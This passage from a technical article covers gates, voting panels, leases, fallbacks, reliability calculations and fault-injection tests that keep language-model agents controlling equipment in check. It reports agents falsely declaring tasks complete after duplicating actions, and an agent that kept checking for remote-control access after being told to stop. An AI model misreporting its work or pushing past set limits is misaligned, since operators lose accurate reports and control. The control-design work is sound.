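3. It selects two, four or seven reviewers, with more for riskier changes. The reviewers are language-model agents with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The selection rules limit how many may come from one model family and how strongly their past errors may correlate.
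4. Each reviewer works alone in a sealed environment and signs its vote. The signature covers the exact change, the evidence and the current state of the system, so nobody can reuse the vote later.
5. The system weights each vote by that reviewer's record. A confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks the change whatever the total.
6. A separate gate checks the votes and carries out the change. The reviewers can't change anything themselves.

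He and Yu tested a prototype on synthetic scenarios, some modelled on public incidents. The main results come from 370 scenarios they hadn't used to tune the system, 120 of which were unsafe. They ran each scenario five times.

| System | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Without weighting by record | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
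| Without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| With generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| With one model family throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Single agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Fixed rules only | 34.7% | 2.1% |

Several copies of one compact model were no better than a single agent at catching unsafe changes. This fits the evidence on shared errors, though the model's weakness may also explain part of the result. Giving agents specific roles mattered almost as much as using different models. An agent told to look for lost backups is more likely to notice one than an agent told to check safety in general.

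The fall from 18.5 to 0.3 percent probably exaggerates what voting alone can do. The single agent was checking its own work, so some of the improvement may come from having any other agent check it. He and Yu also wrote the scenarios and the roles, and the two match closely. For example, one reviewer was responsible for backups, and one test hazard was deleting the only backup. A hazard that no role covers could get through more easily. The main results also leave out ambiguous scenarios, where the right answer was to reject the change or ask for more information. Such scenarios are common when a sensor is doubtful.

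In a simulation, unsafe approvals rose as the reviewers' errors became more correlated, from 0.1 percent with no correlation to 0.8 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4 percent at full correlation. The system relies on correlations estimated from past cases, and these estimates can go out of date whenever a provider updates a model.

The typical delay was 1.5 seconds with two reviewers and 4.1 seconds with seven. These delays would suit the tank but not a moving robot. Seven reviewers cost about 8 cents per check, or roughly $115 a day at one decision a minute, while two would cost $7 a day. If the panel rejected safe commands at the same rate on the tank, it would refuse about 45 of them a day. Requiring a vote only for large increases in power would reduce both the expense and the number of safe commands refused.

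### Voting before seeing the other answers

An agent that sees another's answer may adopt it. Suppose the second of the tank's two agents copies the first 30 percent of the time and otherwise decides independently. If the first errs dangerously in 1 percent of decisions, both err in about 0.3 percent, the same rate as with shared causes. Copying would undo most of the benefit even if the agents used different models and separate sensors.

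The tank's agents should therefore send their votes directly to the PLC, which keeps them hidden until all have arrived or the deadline has passed. Discussion can still be useful after a failed vote, since one agent may have noticed something the others missed. The original votes should stay on record so that an operator can see which agents changed position and why.

Agents that vote separately can still rely on the same evidence. In the cloud system, every reviewer reads the proposing agent's account of why the change is needed, so one misleading account could sway the whole panel. He and Yu list hidden instructions in that material as a remaining risk. The tank's agents should instead start from the sensor readings, preferably not all from the same sensor. He and Yu didn't compare secret voting with open voting, so their results can't show how much secrecy contributes.

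Running the same model with a new random seed adds the least diversity. Using a different role or model helps more, but all of these voters can still fail together if they share a bad sensor reading. A voter that uses another sensor and a physical calculation, like the monitor's energy balance, shares the fewest causes of failure with the others.

### When four members are needed

Three agents can outvote one faulty member only if a trusted component counts the votes. Byzantine agreement is designed for groups that have no such component and whose members may send conflicting messages to one another. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

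Suppose three pumping stations, A, B and C, must all run or all stop, with no central controller. B is faulty and tells A to run and C to stop. A asks C what B said, and C truthfully answers "stop". A now has two conflicting reports and can't tell whether B or C is at fault.

With a fourth station, D, the working stations can agree on what to do. A, C and D tell each other what they heard from B. If B is faulty, all three then have the same three reports, so they take the majority and act the same way. If D is faulty instead, A and C each still have two true reports out of three. In general, a group needs 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so four for one fault and seven for two. Unforgeable signatures reduce this number, but only if messages arrive within a known time.

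The tank needs only three agents to outvote a faulty one, because each agent sends its vote directly to the PLC, which counts the votes. A fleet of robots with no central controller might need four or more to agree on which robot enters a narrow aisle.

Byzantine agreement also can't correct a shared mistake. If all four stations have the wrong capacity for the same reservoir, they will agree and overfill it. The guarantee covers up to f faulty members, but a common cause can make every member faulty at once. As He and Yu point out, if an agent proposes deleting a company's only backups, an agreement protocol will delete them on every computer.

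### When the agents disagree

Existing systems that compare two programs treat disagreement as a fault and don't try to work out which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

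The tank, with its baseline controller to fall back on, can respond by degrees.

| What the votes show | What the PLC does |
|---|---|
| At least two proposals within 5 kW of each other | Sends the median to the command gate |
| Two agree, but the third proposes much less heat | Blocks any increase for a minute and asks again with fresh readings |
| No two agree | Keeps to the lowest of the proposals and the current power, and asks again |
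| No agreement on the second attempt | Hands control to the baseline controller and calls an operator |
| Only two agents reply | Requires both to agree |
| Only one agent replies | Hands control to the baseline controller |

The gate must still check the winning command, because all three agents can agree on something forbidden. The gate keeps retesting and the expiry timer keeps running while the PLC waits for another vote. If the third agent still objects after the second request, the PLC can follow the other two but should log the objection.

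An agent that loses many votes may be faulty, but flight 1829 shows why the PLC shouldn't silently exclude it. The PLC should alert an operator, who can check all three agents against a separate probe and the power meter. If the operator removes one agent, the other two must agree before the power can rise.

A long run without disagreements doesn't necessarily mean the agents are making fewer mistakes. If the suppliers of two agents switch to the same underlying model, disagreements may become rarer because the agents now make the same mistakes. Engineers should therefore know which model and version each agent uses, and measure the shared errors again whenever one changes.

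## When may the agent take control again?

Suppose the agent orders the PLC to drain 300 litres from the full tank, and the connection drops before the PLC replies. When the connection returns, the agent can't tell whether the PLC has drained the water. If it repeats an order that the PLC has already carried out, the tank holds 400 litres instead of 700, and its process safety time falls from about 10 minutes to under 6.

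### A command with no reply

The command may have been lost, it may be stuck in a network queue and arrive later, or the PLC may have drained the water and only its reply was lost. If the level has fallen to 700 litres, the PLC has drained the water. If it is still 1,000 litres, the command could be either lost or late.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine recent models act when they can't tell whether an action took effect, using simulated software services such as billing and email. When only the reply was lost and the agent could check the result, the strongest models wrongly repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they wrongly repeated it in 56 percent. In 90 percent of all runs with a duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed.

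Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem if delays have no limit. An agent that always finishes the job after a command is lost must eventually resend the command. Until then, it can't tell whether the original was lost or is only late, so if the delay is long enough, both copies take effect. A known maximum delay solves this, because the agent can wait until the original can no longer arrive and then check.

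An expiry time sets that maximum. The tank's PLC rejects any decision based on readings more than a minute old, so it will not carry out a drain command delayed by more than a minute. The agent's local software can wait that long, check that the drain valve is closed and the level unchanged, and then send the command again.

Numbering the commands avoids the wait. The PLC stores each command's number with its outcome. If the same number arrives again, the PLC returns the stored outcome without draining more water. In Li's tests, offering such numbers for every action cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the number off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

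Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, accept only two justifications for a retry. Either there is proof that the original attempt has ended without any effect, or the receiver guarantees that a repeat with the same number won't act twice. For the drain command, the possible outcomes are:

| Response to silence | Command lost | Command still on its way | Command done, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
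| Repeat with the same number | 300 litres drained | 300 litres drained | 300 litres drained |
| Repeat with a new number | 300 litres drained | 600 litres drained | 600 litres drained |
| Don't repeat, and report the outcome as unknown | Nothing drained | 300 litres drained | 300 litres drained |

The guarantee lasts only as long as the receiver keeps the numbers, which was 24 hours in the service Liu and colleagues simulated. The tank's PLC should therefore store them in memory that survives a restart. It should also reject a repeated number that comes with a different amount.

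Ordinary software should attach the numbers, because a model can pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid number and an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid number in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

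An order to drain a tank to 700 litres is safer to repeat than an order to drain 300 litres from it, just as a target temperature is safer to repeat than an order to raise or lower the temperature by a set amount. But a late copy of the order can still do harm if an operator has refilled the tank in the meantime, so the order also needs an expiry time.

### An agent that runs a coating machine

Lost replies also matter on real equipment. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent run a magnetron sputtering system, a vacuum chamber in which a plasma knocks atoms off a piece of material so that they settle elsewhere as a thin film. The agent had to make an X-ray mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick.

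The agent received the target and the deposition rates from the laboratory's records. It wrote recipes in the machine's own language and submitted them through a Model Context Protocol connection. The machine's control software checked the agent's permissions and enforced the interlocks. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5 in the first session and on Claude Fable 5.1 after that.

In the first two mirrors, the layer pairs were about 20 percent too thick, mainly because carbon was building up about 30 percent faster than the recorded rate. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its recipe and came within 2.26 percent of the target, then within 0.79 percent after another correction, where success required coming within 3 percent. The evidence comes from four mirrors on one machine, and the team never made the planned comparison mirror from a human-written recipe. The lead author also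 owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 defects, many of them in that company's products.

Penkov and colleagues describe four hazards that they expect in any equipment interface for agents. For each hazard, the table adds a protection for the tank.

| Hazard | On the sputtering system | Protection for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A reply doesn't mean the action happened | The software replies as soon as it accepts a command, and later refusals appear only in a log | Check the power meter after every change |
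| A lost connection hides the outcome | The connection software repeats only requests to read, because a repeated command could toggle a valve twice | Number the commands, then check the valve and level |
| A failure can be silent or slow | The software discarded a wrongly formatted power-supply command without an error, and an abort took about 30 seconds to finish | Treat the heater as on until the meter reads zero |
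| A reading can be out of date | Old alarms stay on the list until an operator resets it | Put a time on every reading, and record when each alarm starts and ends |

The slow abort is dangerous because the abort command returns immediately. An agent that took its return as proof that the machine was safe could start new work while the machine was still shutting down. A message on the operator's screen could also stall the shutdown until someone dismissed it. Control should therefore stay with the fallback until measurements show that the equipment has reached its safe state.

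A pause wasn't a safe state on this machine either. In five runs, a pressure setting didn't take effect and the recipe paused. Nobody had defined a hold state, so the pause didn't close any valves and the gas stayed on. Each time, the agent resent the pressure setting and the recipe continued.

A machine can return the correct series of replies even when the task has failed. One recipe ran to the end without an alarm although the operator had forgotten to load the glass, because the machine had no sensor to detect whether the glass was there.

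### Telling a refusal from a lost connection

On the sputtering system, a disabled interface, a missing access key and a missing software licence all look like an unreachable server. The agent needs to distinguish these refusals from a lost connection, because repeating a refused command is pointless, whereas after a lost connection it should check what happened.

*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Model Context Protocol servers for common industrial protocols. Every reply has the same four fields: whether the action succeeded, any data, the reason for any error, and details such as timing and the number of attempts. If the settings forbid an agent to write a value, the reply marks the attempt as failed and gives the reason. The software also rejects an attempt to write 70,000 to a register that can hold at most 65,535. Keeping only the lowest 16 bits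 would have stored 4,464 without reporting an error.

With the OPC UA protocol, the software reads the industrial server's status before each operation and reconnects if the read fails, so the agent can recover from a server restart without starting a new session. But a healthy status shows only that the server is answering.

The tests covered 870 runs on simulated devices, all on one computer, with fixed scripts in place of a language model. All 210 runs with deliberate errors, such as a value of the wrong type, produced a clear error message. In all 10 runs of one stress test, the connection over MQTT, a messaging protocol, was still down one second after its server restarted, but it recovered in other tests that allowed three seconds. A single failed call just after a restart is therefore weak evidence of a lasting fault.

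### Leases tied to the current state

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses leases to stop a restarted agent from acting on old information. Its language-model agents control lights, speakers and a television in a smart home. An agent needs a lease from the main agent before it can change a device. The lease specifies the agent, the device, the permitted operation and range of values, and an expiry time. It also records which version of the home's shared state and rules the main agent used. The device's software rejects a command if the lease is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the command or is tied to an old version.

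In a demonstration, the researchers restarted an agent, which then tried to send a command from before the restart. The main agent rejected the command because the shared state had changed, and the restarted agent had to load the new state and request a new lease. In the tests, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. The demonstration covered about ten smart-home devices at one site and assumed that agents may crash but won't attack the system.

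The tank could use similar leases, but the PLC should issue them, not another language model. The version number should change when a valve moves, an alarm starts, the operating mode changes or the water level shifts noticeably. It shouldn't change with every 0.1 °C, because the temperature can change that much in about four seconds at full power, so a decision that took 34 seconds would always be out of date. The command gate already checks the temperature separately.

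HearthNet may also give an unfinished task to another agent under a new lease. The lease shows that the new agent has permission, but not whether the old agent's command took effect. The new agent might therefore repeat a command that has already been carried out, which does no harm if the command switches off a lamp but might if it drains the tank.

### The return sequence

The solar telescope returns control to its remote model after a single successful call, as Tong and colleagues describe. That is tolerable when a mistake costs an observation. For the tank, suppose the agent has gone silent and the PLC is holding the water at 60 °C. A more careful return has six steps:

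1. **Hold the fallback.** The PLC stays in control when the agent starts answering again. It also cancels every old command and lease, so nothing from before the failure can take effect.
2. **Find the cause.** Someone saves the logs before restarting anything, since a restart can erase the evidence. A broken network link may only need repair, but after a forbidden command, someone has to work out why the agent sent it.
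3. **Refresh the agent's state.** The PLC sends both probe readings, the water level, the valve positions, the measured heater power and any unfinished operations. The agent reports what it believes about the tank, and the monitor compares this with its own readings.
4. **Require a reset.** An operator confirms that the agent may return. The reset gives permission but doesn't change the heater power, and the agent's account can't perform it.
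5. **Match the outputs.** The agent starts from the heater's present power, so the handover causes no jump.
6. **Restore authority in stages.** The agent regains its normal limits only after it has worked under tighter ones.

Refreshing the agent's state isn't enough by itself, because the latest description of the equipment can still be wrong. Before running the sputtering system, Penkov and colleagues found that its configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped. The emulator used for rehearsals read the same file, so recipes that worked there would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine.

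The agent's behavior was also a good reason to keep the reset out of its control. The control software rejected three of its uploads because an operator hadn't switched the machine to remote control. The agent's instructions were to stop, but it kept checking whether remote control had become available. If it had been able to switch the machine to remote control itself, only its instructions would have prevented it from doing so.

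In a bumpless transfer, control changes hands without a jump in output. Suppose the PLC is supplying 10 kW to hold 60 °C, and the agent's last command before the failure was 80 kW. Restoring that command would raise the power by 70 kW at once. Instead, the PLC gives the agent a target of 60 °C and waits until the agent's proposed power is within 5 kW of the present power before handing over control. The target can then rise gradually to 70 °C.

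The same problem can occur when the PLC takes over. Its temperature loop normally keeps a running total of past errors and uses that total to set the heater's power. If the total keeps growing while the agent is in control, the loop may start at full power. To prevent this, the idle loop should keep adjusting its total so that its output matches the heater's actual power.

The stages for the tank might be:

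| Stage | What the agent can do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose heater powers, which the PLC records but doesn't use | 30 proposals in a row within 5 kW of the baseline controller |
| Limited | Set the heater between 0 and 30 kW | Two hours without a fallback |
| Normal | Set the heater between 0 and 100 kW, subject to the gate | None |

The shadow stage takes half an hour at one decision a minute, or 30 decisions. An agent that gets one proposal in ten wrong has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, chance of passing. If it gets only one in a hundred wrong, the chance is 74 percent. The stage is therefore likely to catch a badly broken agent but also likely to miss rare errors, so the gate and monitor have to keep working at every stage.

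### Why the agent should wait

Some failures come and go. Suppose a loose cable interrupts the agent's connection for five seconds every minute, and the PLC switches to the fallback after three seconds without a connection. If the PLC returns control as soon as the connection works, it will switch to the fallback 1,440 times a day. A minimum wait of 10 minutes before returning control cuts this to at most 144. If every new interruption also restarts the wait, the agent doesn't regain control until the connection has worked for 10 minutes without a break.

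Rapid switching can also upset the process even when both controllers work well. Suppose that, at worst, each switch doubles the gap between the water's temperature and its target, and that either controller then halves the gap every five minutes. After a wait of t minutes, each switch has multiplied the gap by

2 × 0.5^(t/5).

Switching every two minutes multiplies the gap by about 1.5 each time. Switching every five minutes leaves it unchanged, and switching every 10 minutes halves it each time. The minimum wait therefore has to be long enough for the process to settle.

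The wait applies only to giving control back to the agent. The fallback must always be able to act immediately, even if the agent regained control a second ago.

After a brief network failure, the agent can also return after a waiting time, without an operator's reset, if the cause is known and the baseline controller has kept the tank steady. The PLC could allow, say, two automatic returns a day and then block further returns until someone investigates. After a forbidden command, or a mismatch between the ordered and measured power, a person should approve every return.

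### Should an agent plan the recovery?

Recovering from an equipment fault can take several steps in the right order. Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether language models can find such a sequence in state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the permitted moves between them. They generated 20 random machines at each of ten sizes, from 4 to 25 states. The model had to find a path from a fault state to normal operation. Software followed the path and reported any forbidden move, and the model could try again up to five times.

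| Model | Valid path on first attempt, by machine size | Valid path within five retries, by machine size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70–100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (a small open-weight model) | 25–95% | 30–95% |

Llama did worst on the larger machines. It often repeated paths it had been told to avoid, so extra attempts helped little. If every attempt failed, the experiment kept the last path, but a plant would have to stay in its fallback.

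The perfect scores came from easy tests. Most of the shortest paths had only two or three steps, and an ordinary search program can find the shortest path in a 25-state machine every time, almost instantly. The machines also had no temperatures, delays or dangerous states. When Vyas and Mercangöz had a model predict a real quantity, the temperature of a laboratory heater, its estimate was 3.3 °C too high after just 30 seconds. A recovery plan therefore needs a proper simulation rather than the model's own forecast.

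Vyas and colleagues added such a simulation in their June 2026 study. When software detects a fault, one language-model agent chooses a path back to an acceptable state and another chooses the pump, valve or setpoint changes. A simulator tests this plan, and fixed rules check the result against the interlocks and operating limits. If the plan fails, the agents receive the reasons and try again.

The researchers used two simulated plants, with 10 runs for each fault and model. One plant mixed liquids from several tanks, and the other was a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket.

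| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper's totals for the mixing plant, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, include ten more runs per model that it doesn't assign to a fault. For the reactor, the researchers counted a run as failed whenever the system had to use its built-in fallback, so a failure doesn't mean that the plant became unsafe.

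GPT-4o-mini's errors with the weakened pump show the risk of giving a planner too many options. It always switched on the equipment it needed, but it also switched on the main pump, which the plan had left off because of the fault. Limiting its choices to the equipment in the approved plan would have prevented this.

The test conditions were still far from those in a real plant. The agents received the fault's identity from the system, and the simulator could test a plan only against faults that engineers had already modelled. Vyas and colleagues also assume that the simulator represents the plant well, and they leave sensor noise and unmodelled behaviour to future work. In a real emergency, identifying the fault may be the hardest part, and a plan that works in the simulator could fail because it was tested against the wrong fault.

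An agent can reasonably propose a recovery plan while a fallback keeps the equipment safe. On the tank, it might suggest how to refill and reheat the water after a repair, and the PLC could check each step before an operator approves the plan. If the agent itself failed, it shouldn't plan its return to control, because the fault that made it send a bad command could also affect the plan.

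## How reliable must the protection be, and how is it tested?

The tank's gate, monitor and trip can all fail, so a designer has to decide how often failure is tolerable and then show that the equipment fails no more often than that. Process engineers commonly use layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails to stop it, and compare the result with a target. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) dates the method's general use to a 2001 textbook.

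### From bad commands to a damaged tank

Suppose the agent writes setpoints, and one decision in 10,000 is a violating command that would damage the tank if nothing stopped it, such as a setpoint of 95 °C. The gate misses 1 percent of these commands, and the trip fails 1 percent of the times it has to act.

| Step | Calculation | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,440 × 365 | 525,600 |
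| Violating commands | 525,600 ÷ 10,000 | About 53 |
| Commands that get past the gate | 53 × 0.01 | About 0.53 |
| Commands that the trip also fails to stop | 0.53 × 0.01 | About 0.005 |

That is one damaged tank about every 190 years. If the target is 0.0001 harmful events a year, or one in 10,000 years, this rate is about 50 times too high. The target is only an illustration, and a real one would depend on who could get hurt.

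A demand is an occasion on which a protective function has to act, and the trip's 1 percent is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) counts a layer only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the problem, and can prevent the unsafe state. The tank's heartbeat and watchdog don't count here because an agent that sends a 95 °C setpoint is still running normally. The baseline controller doesn't count either, because it would carry out the setpoint.

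Multiplying the two percentages is valid only if the gate and the trip fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as a shared temperature probe that reads low, would make both fail together. The agent's errors may not be independent of each other either. An agent with a wrong instruction can send the same bad command every minute, and a gate that misses it once will probably miss it every time.

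A second trip that also fails 1 percent of the time would cut harmful events to 0.00005 a year, half the target. But if the two trips shared a tenth of their failures, the rate would still be about six times the target. It may be easier to have the agent make fewer decisions. The PLC can hold a setpoint for hours, so the agent could choose one every hour instead of every minute. At the same error rate per decision, it would issue 0.9 violating commands a year instead of 53, leading to about 0.00009 harmful events, which meets the target without new hardware.

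### Failures that stay hidden

The trip may sit idle for months. If its relay contacts weld together in that time, nobody notices until the trip is needed. A proof test checks for such hidden failures, for example by feeding the trip a false reading of 81 °C and confirming that the heater loses power.

Suppose the trip develops a hidden failure once in 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and someone tests it every year. The failure is equally likely to happen at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average PFD is therefore

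failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01.

This is the 1 percent in the LOPA calculation. Halving the test interval halves the PFD, as long as the test finds every hidden failure. The last column of the table applies if the test finds 90 percent of them and the rest remain until someone replaces the trip after 10 years.

| Test interval | PFD, perfect test | Harmful events a year, perfect test | PFD, test that finds 90% |
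|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1 month | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.011 |
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 2 years | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

Weekly testing would bring the tank to its target if the test were perfect, but with the imperfect test the PFD stays at about 0.01, because the failures it misses contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.01 by themselves. Past a certain point, making the test more thorough lowers the PFD more than running it more often.

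The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a larger example, a pressure shutdown with three sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. With perfect yearly tests, the system reduces risk by a factor of 717. With imperfect tests, the factor drops to 295, and the valves account for about 80 percent of the remaining PFD. The calculation assumes that the valve test finds 85 percent of failures. The other 15 percent are internal leaks, which the test misses because it checks that the valve closes in time but not whether it leaks once closed.

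### Integrity levels and the demand rate

The international standard IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses one measure for functions that rarely have to act and another for those that act often or continuously. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) puts the boundary at one demand a year. A function with no more demands than that is in low-demand mode and is measured by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). A function that has more demands, or that keeps the equipment safe continuously, is measured by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

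| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

With the gate working, the trip faces about 0.53 demands a year, so it is in low-demand mode, and its PFD of 0.01 is at the better end of SIL 1. Without the gate, all 53 violating commands reach the trip, about one a week. The low-demand formula would then overstate the number of harmful events, at 53 × 0.01, or 0.53 a year, because the trip breaks only once in 50 years and someone would repair it after the first damaged tank.

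The formula fails because it assumes that a test usually finds a broken trip before the next demand arrives. With a demand every week and a test every year, the demand nearly always comes first, so the tests hardly help. Almost every hidden failure leads to a harmful event, and the tank has about 0.02 harmful events a year, the same as the trip's failure rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* likewise states that in high-demand mode the hazard rate equals the rate of dangerous failures. The trip's rate of 0.02 a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still SIL 1.

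In the same comparison, the gate stops 99 percent of violating commands but reduces harmful events only about fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.005 a year.

The 99 percent figure also needs justification. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. It limits an ordinary control system used as a protection layer to a risk reduction factor below 10. To claim more credit, a designer has to build the layer to IEC 61511's requirements. If the tank's gate is ordinary PLC code, the designer can therefore credit it in LOPA with stopping less than 90 percent of violating commands. More than five a year would then reach the trip, which would put the trip back in high-demand mode.

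### How many trials are enough?

The calculation started from one violating command in 10,000 decisions, and somebody has to show that the agent is that good. If its true rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true violation rate is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no violations in 30,000 trials is about 5 percent. A tester who sees none in that many trials can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed without a violation is three divided by the claimed rate. If one violation occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

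| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| The gate misses fewer than 1% of forbidden commands | About 300 forbidden commands |
| The agent violates a limit in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions | About 30,000 decisions, or 21 days at one a minute |
| The whole tank suffers fewer than 0.0001 harmful events a year | About 30,000 years of operation |

Nobody can test the whole tank for 30,000 years, so designers test each layer separately and multiply the failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the layers fail independently. A thousand test decisions without a violating command support only the claim that fewer than 3 in 1,000 decisions produce one. At one decision a minute, that rate would allow almost 1,600 violating commands a year.

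The trials also have to resemble real use. An agent that holds a full tank at 70 °C for three weeks makes 30,000 decisions, but they show little about how it would handle a half-empty tank with a faulty probe. Similarly, sending the same forbidden command 300 times tests only one of the gate's rules.

These limitations are a good reason to rely on the agent as little as possible. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on agents that help run X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. It treats such an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety controller. Limits on travel, speed and exposure belong in the instrument's firmware or control layer where possible, and otherwise in fixed code, so that they hold whatever the model does.

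### Breaking the system on purpose

Faults are rare in normal operation, so testers create them deliberately, a method called fault injection. The tank's test plan needs a measurable pass criterion for each fault, and each test should start from the worst conditions that the gate permits.

| Fault | How to create it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cut link | Unplug the cable between the local computer and the PLC | The PLC's own loop takes over within 4 seconds |
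| Delayed replies | Hold each reply for 70 seconds | The PLC carries out none of them and falls back within 150 seconds of the last accepted decision |
| Frozen agent | Suspend the agent while its local software keeps sending heartbeats | Fallback within 150 seconds, after at most 3.6 °C of warming in a full tank |
| Stale data | Send the agent a ten-minute-old temperature with a current timestamp | The monitor flags any error above 2 °C and blocks increases in power |
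| Forbidden command | Order a 95 °C setpoint, then 100 kW with the water at 77 °C | The gate rejects and logs both, and neither reaches the heater |
| Contradictory commands | Send a plan for 10 kW with a command for 100 kW, several times | The monitor blocks each increase, then hands over to the baseline controller within ten minutes |
| Dead gate | Stop the gate's program in the PLC | No agent command reaches the heater, and the baseline controller takes over within 150 seconds |
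| All agents stop together | Block the model provider that they share | The baseline controller takes over within 150 seconds, and the PLC calls an operator |

Any of these tests fails if the SIS trip has to act, even if the tank is undamaged, because the layer under test didn't work. After each fault ends, the tester should also check that the agent doesn't regain control by itself before the return conditions are met. The plan should also include a day without injected faults to count spurious trips.

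The test plan should cover combinations of faults as well as single faults, because a provider outage could delay replies, stop all the agents and then bring them back with old data.

### What injected faults do to agents

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a fault injector between agents and their software tools. The injector could delay, drop or alter a tool's reply, or return an error. The researchers based the mix of faults on 57,240 problem reports and code changes from public tool projects. They ran 25 tasks with two open-weight models and three kinds of agent software.

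The agents still finished more than 90 percent of their runs, but their average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A test that checks only whether the agent finishes would miss most of the damage. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no more of its score under faults than the one with 20 billion. Most of the injected faults were permanent, because people tend to report problems that persist. Iannillo and colleagues call this mix a stress test, and it doesn't predict how often faults occur in service. A language model scored the runs, whereas the tank's tests can be scored using the water temperature.

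Testers also need to know whether a fix works. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a normal run, then replays it with one tool reply changed. After the developer applies a fix, it injects the same fault again. Across 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77.

All five agents did worst when a tool returned plausible but bad data. In one scenario, three agents presented India's 2011 census figure as its current population, although the tool's reply included the year. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no fix raised it above about 4 in 10 on stale data. Retrying doesn't help when the tool returns the same old value. On the tank, the PLC's check on the age of each reading is more dependable than asking the agent to notice the date.

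When an agent acts on a false reading, testers have to find out what else it had seen by then. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected false information into customer-service tasks. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. That evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, the agent hadn't yet seen the evidence when it first used the fact, so it hadn't ignored a warning.

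The right repair depends on whether the agent had evidence of the error when it acted. Suppose the tank's agent gets a false reading of 60 °C and orders more heat. If its input already included the second probe's reading of 75 °C, the agent failed to use that evidence, and the gate or monitor has to compensate. If the second reading arrived a minute later, the PLC should send both readings together.

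### From simulator to hardware

Fault tests should begin on a simulated tank, where a failure does no damage and engineers can run thousands of tests in parallel. Next, engineers can connect the real PLC, gate and watchdog to the simulated tank to test their timing without heating any water. For the first tests on the real tank, they can limit the heater to 30 kW and station someone at the isolating switch. Each stage can reveal faults that did not appear in the previous one, as the delivery robot's physical tests did.

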